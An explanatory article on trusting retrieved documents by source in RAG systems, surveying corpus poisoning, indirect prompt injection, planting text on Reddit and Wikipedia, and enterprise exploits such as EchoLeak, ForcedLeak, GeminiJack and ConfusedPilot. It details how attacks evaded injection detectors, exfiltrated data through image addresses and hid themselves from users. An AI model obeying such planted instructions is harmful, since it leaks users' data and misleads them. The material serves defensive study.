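# Filtering and weighting retrieved documents by source as a defence for language models

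## What does it mean to trust a retrieved document by its source?

On its own, a language model answers from its training data, which ends at some date and doesn't include a company's private files. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gets around both limits by fetching documents and giving them to the model along with the question. Company assistants, customer-service chatbots and AI search products commonly use RAG. With RAG, whoever wrote the retrieved documents can influence the answer.

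One way to limit that influence is to treat documents differently according to their source. A system might prefer a page from the tax office to one from an unknown blog, or exclude the blog entirely. Such rules depend on provenance, the record of where a document came from, who wrote or changed it, and how it reached the system.

### From question to answer

Suppose an employee asks a company assistant how many weeks of parental leave the firm gives. The assistant has a retrieval corpus, the set of documents it can fetch from, and has already cut each document into short chunks. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested chunk sizes from 128 to 512 characters. An embedding model has turned each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts about similar things have vectors pointing in similar directions.

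The question gets the same treatment. In the notation of Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, the score of a text $T_i$ for a question $Q$ is

$$S(Q, T_i) = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q), f_T(T_i))$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the models that produce the vectors and Sim is usually the cosine of the angle between them. The retriever keeps the chunks with the highest scores. Many systems then run a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and each passage together and scores the pair afresh. In the set-up of Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, the retriever passes on 100 candidates and the reranker keeps five. Those five go into the prompt with the operator's instructions and the employee's question, and the model writes its answer.

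The score depends only on the words of the question and the words of the chunk, not on the author, the web address or the account that uploaded the file. If a stranger copies a paragraph of the staff handbook into a comment box, and the system splits both copies at the same places, the two chunks get the same score. Some systems add a title or an address to the chunk before computing its vector, but it then counts only as more words, often ones the document's author chose. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise describes standard systems as retrieving purely by embedding similarity, with no check on the source's credibility. Similarity is also the quantity an attacker can most easily raise. For this reason, *TriShieldRAG* (2026) gives relevance the smallest weight of the several factors in its proposed ranking formula.

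The parental-leave assistant searches a closed corpus. Somebody at the company chose what went into it and could, in principle, have recorded who supplied each item. An agent that searches the live web instead sends one or more queries to a search engine and reads the results before answering. According to *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), each result gives such an agent an address, a title, a short snippet and, where available, the text of the page. Anyone can publish such a page, and nobody working for the operator chose to include it. The agent does have the address, which a page's author cannot change as freely as the text. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes the choice as one between trust and coverage, because a curated corpus cannot answer every question, while the open web can answer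 nearly all of them but with material of very uneven quality.

### Five passages among millions

Corpus poisoning means placing false or misleading text where a retrieval system will find it. In PoisonedRAG, an early demonstration, the attacker picks a question and a false answer (in one example, that Tim Cook runs OpenAI) and gets five short passages into the corpus. Each passage must score high enough for the retriever to pick it and then lead the model to the false answer. In the harder version, the attacker cannot see the corpus or the retriever and cannot query the model.

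Zou and colleagues reported an attack success rate (the share of attempts that gave the attacker's answer) of about 90%, and 97% on one collection of 2.68 million texts. The size of the corpus gave no protection because the model sees only the few top-ranked chunks, and the five planted passages compete for those places. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) pointed out that the attack works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved.

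The original experiments also left out chunking and reranking. When Nie and colleagues added both, the success rate of the PoisonedRAG passages against GPT-4o fell from 88% to 13% on the Natural Questions dataset. A document built to match a question as a whole loses much of its pull once the system cuts it up, and a reranker prefers passages that read coherently and answer the question. Yang and colleagues found a smaller drop on the same dataset, with a different reranker and a small open model, Llama3-8B. Their figures also separate several kinds of planted text:

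| Planted text | Success without reranker | Success with reranker |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG passages | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| Instructions to the model | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| Plain disinformation, not tuned for retrieval | 37.0% | 27.6% |
| Attack adapted to the reranker | 82.2% | 72.2% |

The last row is discouraging. After showing that rerankers weaken the old attack, each team built a new one designed to work against them, and the version from Nie and colleagues brought the success rate back above 88% on all three of their datasets. These systems are weak by 2026 standards, though. With no attack, the one in the table answered only about a third of its questions correctly, so the attacker was often replacing a wrong answer or no answer.

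Results on newer systems vary widely. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. They put false documents into the agents' search results and counted the reports that endorsed the false conclusion. No reports did so without a planted document, but with one, an average of 54.7% did across six combinations of agent and model. Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports after one document and 54% after three. This is odd because five models, asked to check each document with the help of a search engine, had all judged every document misleading. The agents seem to miss bad documents during other tasks even though they can spot them when asked to check.

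Chen and colleagues ran thirteen models as web-search agents and tried to get them to recommend an attacker's product. Success rates ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Both studies assumed that the planted page reaches the agent, so their figures don't measure how hard it is to get it there.

Planting a false claim can take little work. In *Poisoning AI Training Data* (February 2026), Schneier relayed a journalist's account of putting a page on a personal website that boasted of world-class hot-dog eating. Less than 24 hours later, Google's AI products and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) classes the episode as an AI incident because the chatbots actually spread the falsehood.

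### False statements and planted orders

The hot-dog page contained a false claim that the chatbots treated as true, but it contained no instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that a model will read, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. For example, a product review might contain a line telling the assistant to recommend one brand whatever the customer asks. This can work because a model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and has no built-in mechanism for telling them apart (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026, *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*).

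Recent models have become much better at ignoring injected instructions, at least in the one setting where a direct comparison exists. Chen and colleagues hid text in a web page's code, where visitors would not see it. The text succeeded in 0.3% of cases on average when phrased as an instruction and 2.4% when phrased as a fact. Visible falsehoods succeeded far more often, at 14.2% for a page with forged institutional credentials and 24.8% for several planted pages that appeared to agree independently. Injection may still be a threat, because Ahmed and colleagues measured a 71.4% success rate on undefended chatbots, though they used older models and included some attacks typed in by the user.

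A program can look for planted instructions because they have a recognisable form, but a false statement may have no such form. The detector in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) looks for instruction-like text that conflicts with what the user asked. Tuning it for injections reduced the share of PoisonedRAG passages it flagged from 14.3% to 0.7%. One of those passages gives the wrong number of episodes in a season of a television show and contains no such text for the detector to find. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of poisoned assistant memories, likewise argues that a scanner cannot tell from a text itself whether it is false.

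Filters built to detect false text have not done much better. In *ADMIT* (2025), a fake-news classifier flagged 53 of 2,000 planted passages. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports strong results for RAGuard, a filter that looks for passages that read unevenly or match the question suspiciously well. But the released PoisonedRAG code pastes the target question onto the front of every passage. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) deleted that question and changed nothing else. The retriever still picked up 93% of the passages, but the share that their re-implementation of RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%, which means that much of the filter's success had depended on the pasted question.

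A source rule accepts or rejects a document by its origin, without examining the text. If the parental-leave assistant accepts only pages that the personnel department published, it excludes a stranger's comment whether the comment contains an order, a wrong number or a correct one. Ignoring content makes source-based defence attractive, but it also leads to problems.

### Where a system can use origin

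A system can use knowledge of a document's origin at four points. The earliest is when someone writes the document or the operator admits it to the corpus. A write path is any route by which a person or program can add text to the corpus, and the operator can close some of these paths and put checks on others. This is also the time to attach a source label. Kumar and Sahaym assume that the system binds each document to a source identifier on arrival and ignores any information the document contains about itself. All later uses of origin depend on that label being correct. A live web agent lacks this step because its operator never admits documents to a corpus.

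The system can then filter the retrieved documents before the model sees them, such as with an allowlist (the only sources it may use) or a blocklist (sources it may not use). Or it can keep them all and rank them by a mix of relevance and a source trust score, which measures how much the system relies on a source regardless of what the particular document says. A doubtful page then ranks below a better one but can still reach the model when nothing better exists.

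The last chance to take a document's source into account is when the model writes the answer. The framework of Ahmed and colleagues assembles the prompt so that retrieved text ranks below the operator's policy and cannot override it. Xu (2026), in *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, would let some pages through with a note attached, so that readers of a vendor's product comparison know it comes from the vendor.

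A document that the operator excludes before it reaches the model cannot do harm, but it cannot help either. Labelling a document's source in the prompt keeps the document available, but protects the user only if the model takes the label into account. Labels are also useful after a bad answer, when an investigator traces it back to the source responsible. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the traceback stage.

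### Who is attacking

How well any of this works depends on what the attacker is able to write, and under whose name.

Members of the public can publish on their own websites, in product reviews and on wikis. The journalist with the hot dogs used a personal site, so a rule against unknown personal sites would have been enough to exclude it. That rule would not stop someone from editing a public wiki, because the edit appears under the wiki's address and is trusted as much as the rest of the wiki.

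A forger has no right to write as a trusted source but makes text look as if that source produced it. There are two ways to do this, and they need different remedies. One is to falsify the source label. *TriShieldRAG* guarantees that its ranking step never drops a correctly labelled clean document, but only if the attacker has not spoofed the label. The other is to leave the label alone and make the page look trustworthy with invented credentials and a plausible address, as in the 14.2% result from Chen and colleagues. Their attacker controlled no real government or university domain, so a program that compared the address with a list of real ones would have caught the imitation, which a model judging by the page's appearance often missed.

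An insider has valid rights to write or sign documents, either legitimately or through a stolen account. Zou and colleagues identified insiders as a route into a company's private corpus. The source label on an insider's document is accurate because the named account did write it, so a rule based only on the label provides no grounds for rejecting it.

### Origin is not truth

A well-sourced document can be wrong even without an attacker. Suppose the officer updating the personnel department's page mistypes parental leave as ten weeks instead of twelve. The record of origin correctly shows that the page came from the right department and account and has not been tampered with since. An anonymous colleague has commented under the page that the figure is twelve, but every source rule described above favours the page over the comment, so an employee who asks gets the wrong answer. A source label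 records the route a document took, not whether it is true, and Kumar and Sahaym state explicitly that their work does not cover fluent falsehoods with legitimate provenance.

Xu stresses that a source with an interest in the matter is not necessarily false or malicious, since a vendor may list its specifications accurately and a campaign group may cite primary records. True text can also serve an attack. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) studies pages that are factually correct and closely related to the question but don't answer it, such as a product page that matches a shopper's request except for one essential requirement. Such a page would pass a fact-check, but the agent may still recommend the wrong product.

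Trusting a document by its source means betting that whoever controls that source tends to write truer things than those who don't. The bet is reasonable. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* cites earlier research on misinformation, which found that knowing the source helps to predict falsehood even after reading the content. But that finding is about sources on average, and an attacker who knows which sites a system trusts has a strong incentive to get a page onto one of them.

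## How do attackers place text on reputable websites?

A rule to trust reddit.com or wikipedia.org applies to a whole domain, the part of a web address that identifies the site, but the people who run the site may not have written the page. Users write nearly all the discussions on Reddit, for example, and a comment that a new account posted this morning has the same domain as a thread of careful answers from years ago. Such text is called user-generated content, meaning anything that members of the public can add to a site, such as comments, reviews, forum posts and wiki edits. A domain's reputation reflects the quality of its past pages, so it is weak evidence of the quality of what a stranger adds next.

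Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, measured how often AI search products cite pages like these. They graded each cited source by how hard it is to publish there. The barrier is low for social platforms and personal sites, medium for news organisations and companies with an editorial process, and high for universities and governments. In September 2025 they put 280 questions about party policies in Japan and the United States to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, asking each question five times. The share of citations that went to low-barrier sources ranged from 7.2% for GPT-5 on Japanese politics to 30.9% for Gemini on American politics.

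Those shares may overstate the influence of low-barrier pages, because the answers followed the wording of these pages less closely than that of official party sites or high-barrier pages. Mochizuki and colleagues tested no attacks, and they acknowledge that grading by type of publisher misses differences between pages of the same type, such as a peer-reviewed article and an unreviewed preprint.

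### The routes

The easiest way to place text on a well-known site is to post a comment or forum message. An attacker can add text this way but can't change what others wrote. On a wiki, an attacker can also edit existing text, and the result looks like one continuous article to readers who don't open the edit history. Shops and job boards publish reviews and listings written by customers, sellers and employers. Other sites let users upload files, such as PDFs or slides, and serve them from the site's own domain.

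Some publishers rent out a section of their site to advertisers. The advertiser supplies the articles and the publisher hosts them under its own name, perhaps with a "sponsored" label that a retrieval system may drop when it extracts the text. In its search rules, Google calls this "site reputation abuse" when the aim is to benefit from the host's ranking.

An attacker can also take over a whole domain. Owners lease domain names, and if they stop paying, anyone can buy the name, while old links and lists of trusted sites still point to it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied this risk in ten collections of web images used to train models. For $1,000, a buyer could have taken control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each collection. The researchers checked two of the collections for signs that someone had already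 done this and found none, though attackers had bought expired domains for other purposes, including some that once belonged to banks.

An attacker who breaks into an existing site can use its reputation without waiting to build one. Google notes that hackers often show search engines a different page from the one visitors see, which makes the break-in harder for the owner to notice. An agent that relies on the search engine could then read text the owner has never seen.

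Spammers have long targeted the sites that ranking systems place highly. Fortune (2024) reported that after Google changed its search results in 2023 to favour answers from ordinary people, unscrupulous sites began putting spam links in the places the new algorithm favoured. Before AI answers became the target, 404 Media found companies promoting products on Reddit with AI tools and purchased accounts, hoping to rank highly on Google.

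### Thirteen words on a page that agents keep finding

A deep-research agent may not read an attacker's Reddit post, because the agent writes its own search queries and an outsider can't predict their wording. But Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) showed in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that the attacker may not need to predict the wording, because many different queries lead to the same few pages.

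Researchers gave 176 questions in 11 topics to three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The topics included cancelling an internet contract, dating apps for divorced men over 50 and Mexican restaurants near Austin. They chose topics where people value advice from other users and manipulation could be profitable, so the results aren't representative of web questions in general.

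Pages from eight platforms for user-generated content made up 17–23% of the addresses that the agents retrieved, and more than half of those pages were on Reddit. To find good targets, Zhang and colleagues used a measure of how often a page comes up within a topic:

$$r(p) = \frac{n_p}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions on the topic, and $n_p$ is the number for which a given agent retrieved page $p$. One YouTube video scored 1, the maximum, because OmniThink retrieved it for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners. For every agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a public page that the agent retrieved for two or more questions. Co-STORM and STORM had 37 such pages in common, so an edit to one of those pages could affect both agents.

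Zhang and colleagues intercepted the search results on their way to the agent instead of posting text on the live web. When the chosen page appeared, they added about 13 words to its snippet, recommending a product or business that doesn't exist. The table gives the results for one altered page per topic.

| Share of runs | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text reached the agent (exposure) | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
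| Report cited the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report named the fake product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report named it, counting only exposed runs | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

No report named the fake product unless the planted text had reached the agent, so the figures are linked by

$$\Pr[M] = \Pr[E] \times \Pr[M \mid E]$$

where $E$ is exposure and $M$ is a mention of the product. For STORM, 76.2% times 48.6% gives the 37.1% in the table, up to rounding. The paper's abstract describes the 38–51% range as the share of reports that cite the planted text, but it is the share that name the product among exposed runs. Counting all runs, the attack got its product named 22–37% of the time. Altering three pages per topic raised this to 33–46%.

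When the planted text reached them, the agents recommended an invented roadside-assistance firm in 45–100% of runs but an invented cryptocurrency in 0–30%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an unknown local firm fits naturally into a discussion of alternatives, while an unknown coin arouses more suspicion.

The 13-word result assumes that the search snippet includes the planted text, which favours the attacker. A typical snippet has about 25 words, so the addition made up roughly a third of what the agent read from that page. On the live web, the search engine chooses which words to show, and a comment far down a long thread might never appear in the snippet. A second test instead gave the agents full Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with a planted passage of some 130 words at the end. With three altered pages per topic, 18–31% of all reports named the fake product. The attack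 therefore still works without the favourable snippet, but it needs more text and more pages.

All three agents also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Newer models may do better or worse, since success rates varied widely in the tests by Chen and colleagues described earlier.

For two of the 11 topics, supplements for building muscle and for losing weight, hardly any public page kept coming up, so the attacker had almost nowhere to plant text. But Zhang and colleagues later tried 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts asking whether to take particular supplements, mostly ones that US regulators haven't approved. This time the aim was to get Co-STORM to recommend a compound that doesn't exist. The planted text reached the agent for 99 of the questions (21.5%), and 46 reports (10%) mentioned the compound. The wider range of questions made exposure rarer, but when the text did reach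 the agent, it named the fake compound nearly as often as in the main test.

The researchers couldn't run the attack on commercial agents without publishing false text for everyone to find, so they only counted those agents' citations. On the same 176 questions, 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research went to user-generated content, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI Deep Research, which cited three such pages in total. The difference could come from what each agent retrieves, selects or cites, and an outsider can't tell which. A page can also influence an agent that doesn't cite it.

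Still, Mochizuki and colleagues found the same difference between the two companies in earlier models and on a different subject. A report by the media-software company Muck Rack, summarised in Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025), also found that ChatGPT leaned towards mainstream publications while Gemini regularly cited Wikipedia, Quora and YouTube. The best site for an attacker therefore depends partly on which company's product the victim uses.

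### Would blocking public pages make the answers worse?

If planted comments arrive through eight platforms, an operator could block those platforms. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Co-STORM by running all 176 questions with and without the block. They conclude that blocking stops the attack but degrades the reports, though the evidence that it degrades the reports is weak.

| Average per report | No blocking | Eight domains blocked |
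|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Source diversity | 0.604 | 0.585 |

Prometheus, a language model trained to grade text, scored the quality of each report on coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. The diversity figure is one minus the average similarity between the sources' vectors, so it falls when the sources are more alike. Both measures moved very slightly in the expected direction.

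Neither measure would probably have detected a serious loss. Zhang and colleagues say that the score mostly reflects how well the underlying model writes, and that the diversity figure doesn't fully capture what sets first-hand accounts apart from official pages. A fluent report that recommends a restaurant that closed last year could still get full marks for relevance and depth. Averaging hides more, because only about two of the 12.5 pages per question were user-generated. The answer to a question that only other customers can answer might get much worse without shifting the mean.

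A better test would separate out questions where the useful facts appear mainly in forums, and have people check the answers. It would also let the agent search again for replacements, which Co-STORM didn't do. Without such a test, the small drop isn't enough evidence to say whether blocking ruins these reports or does them almost no harm.

The block also missed at least one site where the public can write. Some of the unpoisoned sample reports on cancelling an internet contract cite the provider's own customer forum, whose domain wasn't on the list.

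Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping the pages and filtering out the planted text. Perplexity measures how hard a passage is for a language model to predict, and it can expose attacks that use algorithms to choose odd strings of words. It failed here because the planted text read more smoothly than real users' comments. A filter that removed high-perplexity passages would therefore have discarded genuine comments and kept the advertisement. Even if low perplexity were treated as suspicious instead, the best of three such detectors would rank a random planted snippet as more suspicious than a random genuine one only 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

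Comparing the finished reports didn't help either. The attack changed only a sentence or two, so a poisoned report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on different questions within a topic were to each other.

The study calculated that using a language model to screen only the snippets retrieved from user-generated pages would require 7–11% more model calls. That increase seems acceptable for a medical or financial product, but the study did not measure how well the screening would work.

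### What has turned up on live websites

Experiments like these show what an attacker could do. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) studied what people have actually placed on websites. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for instructions to AI systems and confirmed 12,075 cases on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

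Site operators had placed the text on their own pages in 80.6% of cases. Another 17.6% were in material that third parties supply to a platform, such as job postings, and only 1.8% were in user comments and similar contributions. Many of the operators seemed to be defending themselves, for example by telling AI crawlers not to reuse personal information. In a wider collection that included two other sources, about a tenth of the cases were attempts to promote something or improve somebody's reputation.

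The injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains than on obscure ones, which somewhat supports preferring well-known sites. But job boards and shopping sites had higher rates of injection, even near the top of the popularity ranking. The injections also tended to last, as 65.8% of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier had contained one then too.

These counts surely understate attacks on reputable sites. Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, and then checked the matches, so they would have missed a short comment recommending an invented restaurant. Common Crawl may also underrepresent social media and pages behind a login. The injections the study found weren't very effective. When 13 models summarised affected pages, small models followed the injected instructions in 4.2% of trials and closed commercial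 models in 0.6%.

False claims without instructions have worked better. Thomas Germain, the BBC journalist behind the hot-dog page mentioned earlier, succeeded without a reputable domain. He used his personal website, which he told Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* doesn't get much traffic. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, so his page had little or no competition. His February 2026 test therefore shows how easily someone can plant a claim on a subject that few other pages cover. On a crowded subject, such as restaurants in a large city, a new page on an unknown site would have to outrank many others, so adding a comment to a page that already ranks well looks easier.

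The BBC found similar tactics around more serious topics, including medical supplements and retirement finances, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. eWeek reported in June that Google responded to Germain's investigation by extending its spam policies to cover AI-generated answers (*Google's AI Search Crackdown Puts Australian Businesses and Regulators on Notice*, 2026).

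AI systems do tend to trust Reddit. That same month, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community for people who experiment with supplements and drugs, said that companies selling peptides and hormone treatments were using it to influence chatbots, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. One moderator described a thread in which an apparently ordinary member asked for advice about cholesterol and posted screenshots from a tracking app, then added a link to the app after others had replied. The moderator believed that the app's makers had written the post and used bots for some of the comments, according to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Neither report shows how many chatbot answers changed as a result.

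### Moderation and its limits

Trusting Reddit or Wikipedia means relying on their volunteers to remove bad material. They remove a lot of it, but a retrieval system may copy a page before anyone corrects it.

Wikipedia regularly publishes complete copies of itself, which developers use instead of crawling the live site. Carlini and colleagues worked out how an attacker could place text in these copies. In 2022, copying the English edition took nearly a day and went through the articles in a predictable order, so the researchers could predict, to within about 30 minutes, when most articles would be copied. An edit made shortly before an article was copied would stay in the published copy even if an editor removed it from the live page soon afterwards.

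"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates, from 18 months of editing records and without making any edits, that an attacker could have got a change into a Wikipedia snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. The figure for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The calculation used cautious assumptions about timing but left out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its power to ban attackers, so a real attack would probably reach fewer pages. But an attacker who wants to change one answer needs only one article. The study concerned training data, but a company that loads a Wikipedia snapshot into its retrieval corpus would also keep the bad edit until its next update.

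Random ordering would make the timing much harder to exploit. If the copying takes $T$ hours and editors need $\Delta$ hours on average to catch a bad edit, the share of articles protected from a randomly timed edit is about

$$1 - \frac{\Delta}{T}$$

If it takes 2.5 hours to catch an edit and 24 hours to make the copy, that comes to roughly 90%. The alternative is to hold the copy back and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. The copy would then be a day older when released.

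These estimates include only edits that someone eventually reversed, so they leave out falsehoods that nobody noticed. Zhang and colleagues describe a Chinese Wikipedia editor who wrote hundreds of fake articles on Russian history. The articles stayed up for more than a decade until someone discovered them in 2022, so waiting a day would not have helped.

For an agent that searches the live web, the search engine's index acts much like the Wikipedia copy. A planted comment does no harm if moderators delete it before the search engine visits the page, but once indexed, it could remain in search results for a time after they remove it. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how long planted comments survive, which leaves a large gap between their success rates and what an attacker could expect in practice.

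Reddit has begun using language models to find brands that plant fake conversations, according to *Reddit's AI is hunting brands that dress marketing slop up* (Vivek, July 2026). MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that this has cut users' exposure to spam by 20% and removes nearly two million fake votes each day. Removing fake votes should make it harder to push a planted comment to the top of a thread. But neither figure measures how many planted recommendations remain, and Zhang and colleagues' attack worked with text at the bottom of a thread and no votes.

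Short comments are the hardest for moderators to judge. As Zhang told 404 Media, real people recommend restaurants too, and a moderator can't ban a recommendation because a chatbot might repeat it. The r/biohackers moderators restricted whole subjects instead. They banned separate new posts about peptides and hormone therapy and, according to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026), confined those discussions to weekly threads. These limits also apply to members with honest questions.

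## How can outsiders write into a company assistant's knowledge base?

Letting a company's assistant search only internal documents could avoid the problems of Reddit and Wikipedia, but it wouldn't keep out all text written by outsiders. These assistants usually search much more than the staff handbook, which strangers can't edit. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions inside Microsoft's office software, draws on the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, according to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Anyone who knows an employee's email address can put text in that mailbox.

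Outsiders can write into the knowledge base in many other ways. Nassi, Cohen and Yair got instructions to Google's Gemini assistant through the subject lines of emails, the titles of calendar events and the names of shared files. Visitors to a company's website fill in enquiry forms that feed its customer database. Ahmed and colleagues consider an attacker who writes a product review or support ticket, which then enters the chatbot's knowledge base. One planted ticket can affect everyone whose question retrieves it, whereas an email normally reaches only its recipients' assistants.

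### Permission to read says nothing about the author

When an employee asks how much parental leave the firm gives, a well-designed assistant searches only what that employee may read, so it won't quote a colleague's salary letter. An email from a stranger to that employee passes this check, because employees may read their own mail and the check doesn't depend on who sent it.

Companies also control who may edit their files, but they check this permission when somebody saves a change. When the assistant later searches the files, it checks only whether the user may read them. A mailbox has few controls on who can write to it, because its purpose is to accept messages from other people.

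In *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* (August 2024), the security company PromptArmor described a flaw in Slack AI, the assistant built into the workplace chat service Slack. An attacker with an account in a company's Slack workspace could use the flaw to steal a secret software key posted in a private channel they couldn't see. The attacker posts instructions in a public channel. When a member of the private channel asks Slack AI about the key, the assistant retrieves both the key and the instructions, then shows a link with the key in its address. Clicking the link sends the key to the attacker's server, as Willison (2024) explained in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*.

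The victim need not have joined the public channel. According to PromptArmor, Slack replied that any member of a workspace can search its public channels without joining them, and called this "intended behavior". The rule is sensible for reading, but it also lets any member put text where every other member's assistant can search it. Willison noted that Slack AI searched uploaded documents too, so an attacker without an account might only need to send an employee a file that the employee then uploads.

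Security researchers call a program in Slack AI's position a confused deputy. It has more access than the attacker, who tricks it into using that access on the attacker's behalf. Slack AI broke no permission rule, because it showed the victim only messages the victim could already read. The harm came from combining the attacker's text with private data in one prompt.

### Emails, forms and invitations

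The attacker in the Slack case probably needed an account. Researchers have since found similar flaws in three other products where anyone outside the company could plant the text.

The first was EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Copilot that Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, reported to Microsoft in January 2025. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot later retrieved the email while answering an ordinary work question, the instructions led it to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and put it in the address of an image. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

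Whoever sends such an email doesn't know what the employee will ask. Aim Labs therefore wrote a very long email, expecting the system to cut it into chunks, and gave the parts headings that presented them as guides to routine matters such as staff onboarding and leave of absence. If an employee asked about parental leave, Copilot could have retrieved the stranger's email alongside the real policy. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for various topics but gives no success rate. Aim Labs did this without knowing which embedding model Copilot used.

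The email also had to get past several filters. Microsoft's detector for planted instructions missed it because Aim Labs phrased the instructions as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Copilot removed outside links from its answers but missed links written in a less common format. The browser loaded images only from a list of approved domains, but the list included a Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request.

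The attacker could obtain anything in the model's context, including the earlier conversation and the files and messages that Copilot had retrieved. Another planted instruction stopped Copilot from mentioning the email. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the result would have looked like a broken image to the employee.

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, had a similar flaw in Agentforce, its platform for AI agents. Companies can use Salesforce's Web-to-Lead form to collect enquiries from website visitors and people they meet at trade fairs. Whatever a visitor types goes into the customer database. Noma Security found the flaw, named it ForcedLeak and reported it in July 2025. According to Noma's account, which Nytro (2025) reposted as *ForcedLeak* on a web forum, the form's name, company and email fields hold 40 to 80 characters, but its description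 field holds 42,000, which leaves plenty of room for instructions.

In the demonstration, an employee asked the agent to look at a new enquiry and answer the questions in it. The agent did so, but it also looked up the email addresses of the company's other prospective customers, as the enquiry instructed, and put them in an image address. Salesforce's list of approved image sources included an expired domain, which Noma bought for $5. Carlini and colleagues had found the same weakness in collections of training images.

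The stranger's enquiry was already a record in the company's own database when the agent read it, so a rule that trusted the database as an internal source would have trusted the enquiry too. To apply a useful source rule, the system would have needed to note that the description came from a public form, separately from where the record was stored.

Noma found a third such flaw, GeminiJack, in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies. An attacker could plant text by sending an email or calendar invitation, or by sharing a Google document, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*. When the victim later ran a relevant search, Gemini retrieved the text and followed it. The text contained instructions to run another search across the victim's mail, calendar and documents, and to send out the results in an image address. The attacker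 had more control than with EchoLeak, because they chose what to search for, such as the sales department's emails, and didn't depend on the subject of the victim's question.

Planted text can cause harms other than leaks. Nassi and colleagues used it to make Gemini switch on appliances in a user's home and to record the user through a Zoom call.

### False answers need no way out

An attacker can change an assistant's answer without taking any data out of the company. RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) studied this in *ConfusedPilot*, using Copilot and an invented clothing company. Their attacker was an employee, not an outsider. The employee could save a file and share it with colleagues, but needed no access to anyone else's documents.

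The attacker first wrote a false sales report that contradicted the genuine one. This failed because Copilot presented both sets of figures with links to both reports, and a manager would have noticed the conflict. The attacker then added a sentence claiming that the false report took precedence over all others, and Copilot gave only the false figures. Another sentence made it leave out the link to the report. When the attacker marked the false report as confidential, Copilot refused to answer the question, even though the genuine report was still available.

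Copilot's answers changed after 74 seconds with one planted false document and 100 genuine ones on the subject, and after nearly seven minutes with 50 false and 500 genuine documents. The false report continued to influence answers after it was deleted because Copilot searched a stored copy, but only for about 42 seconds.

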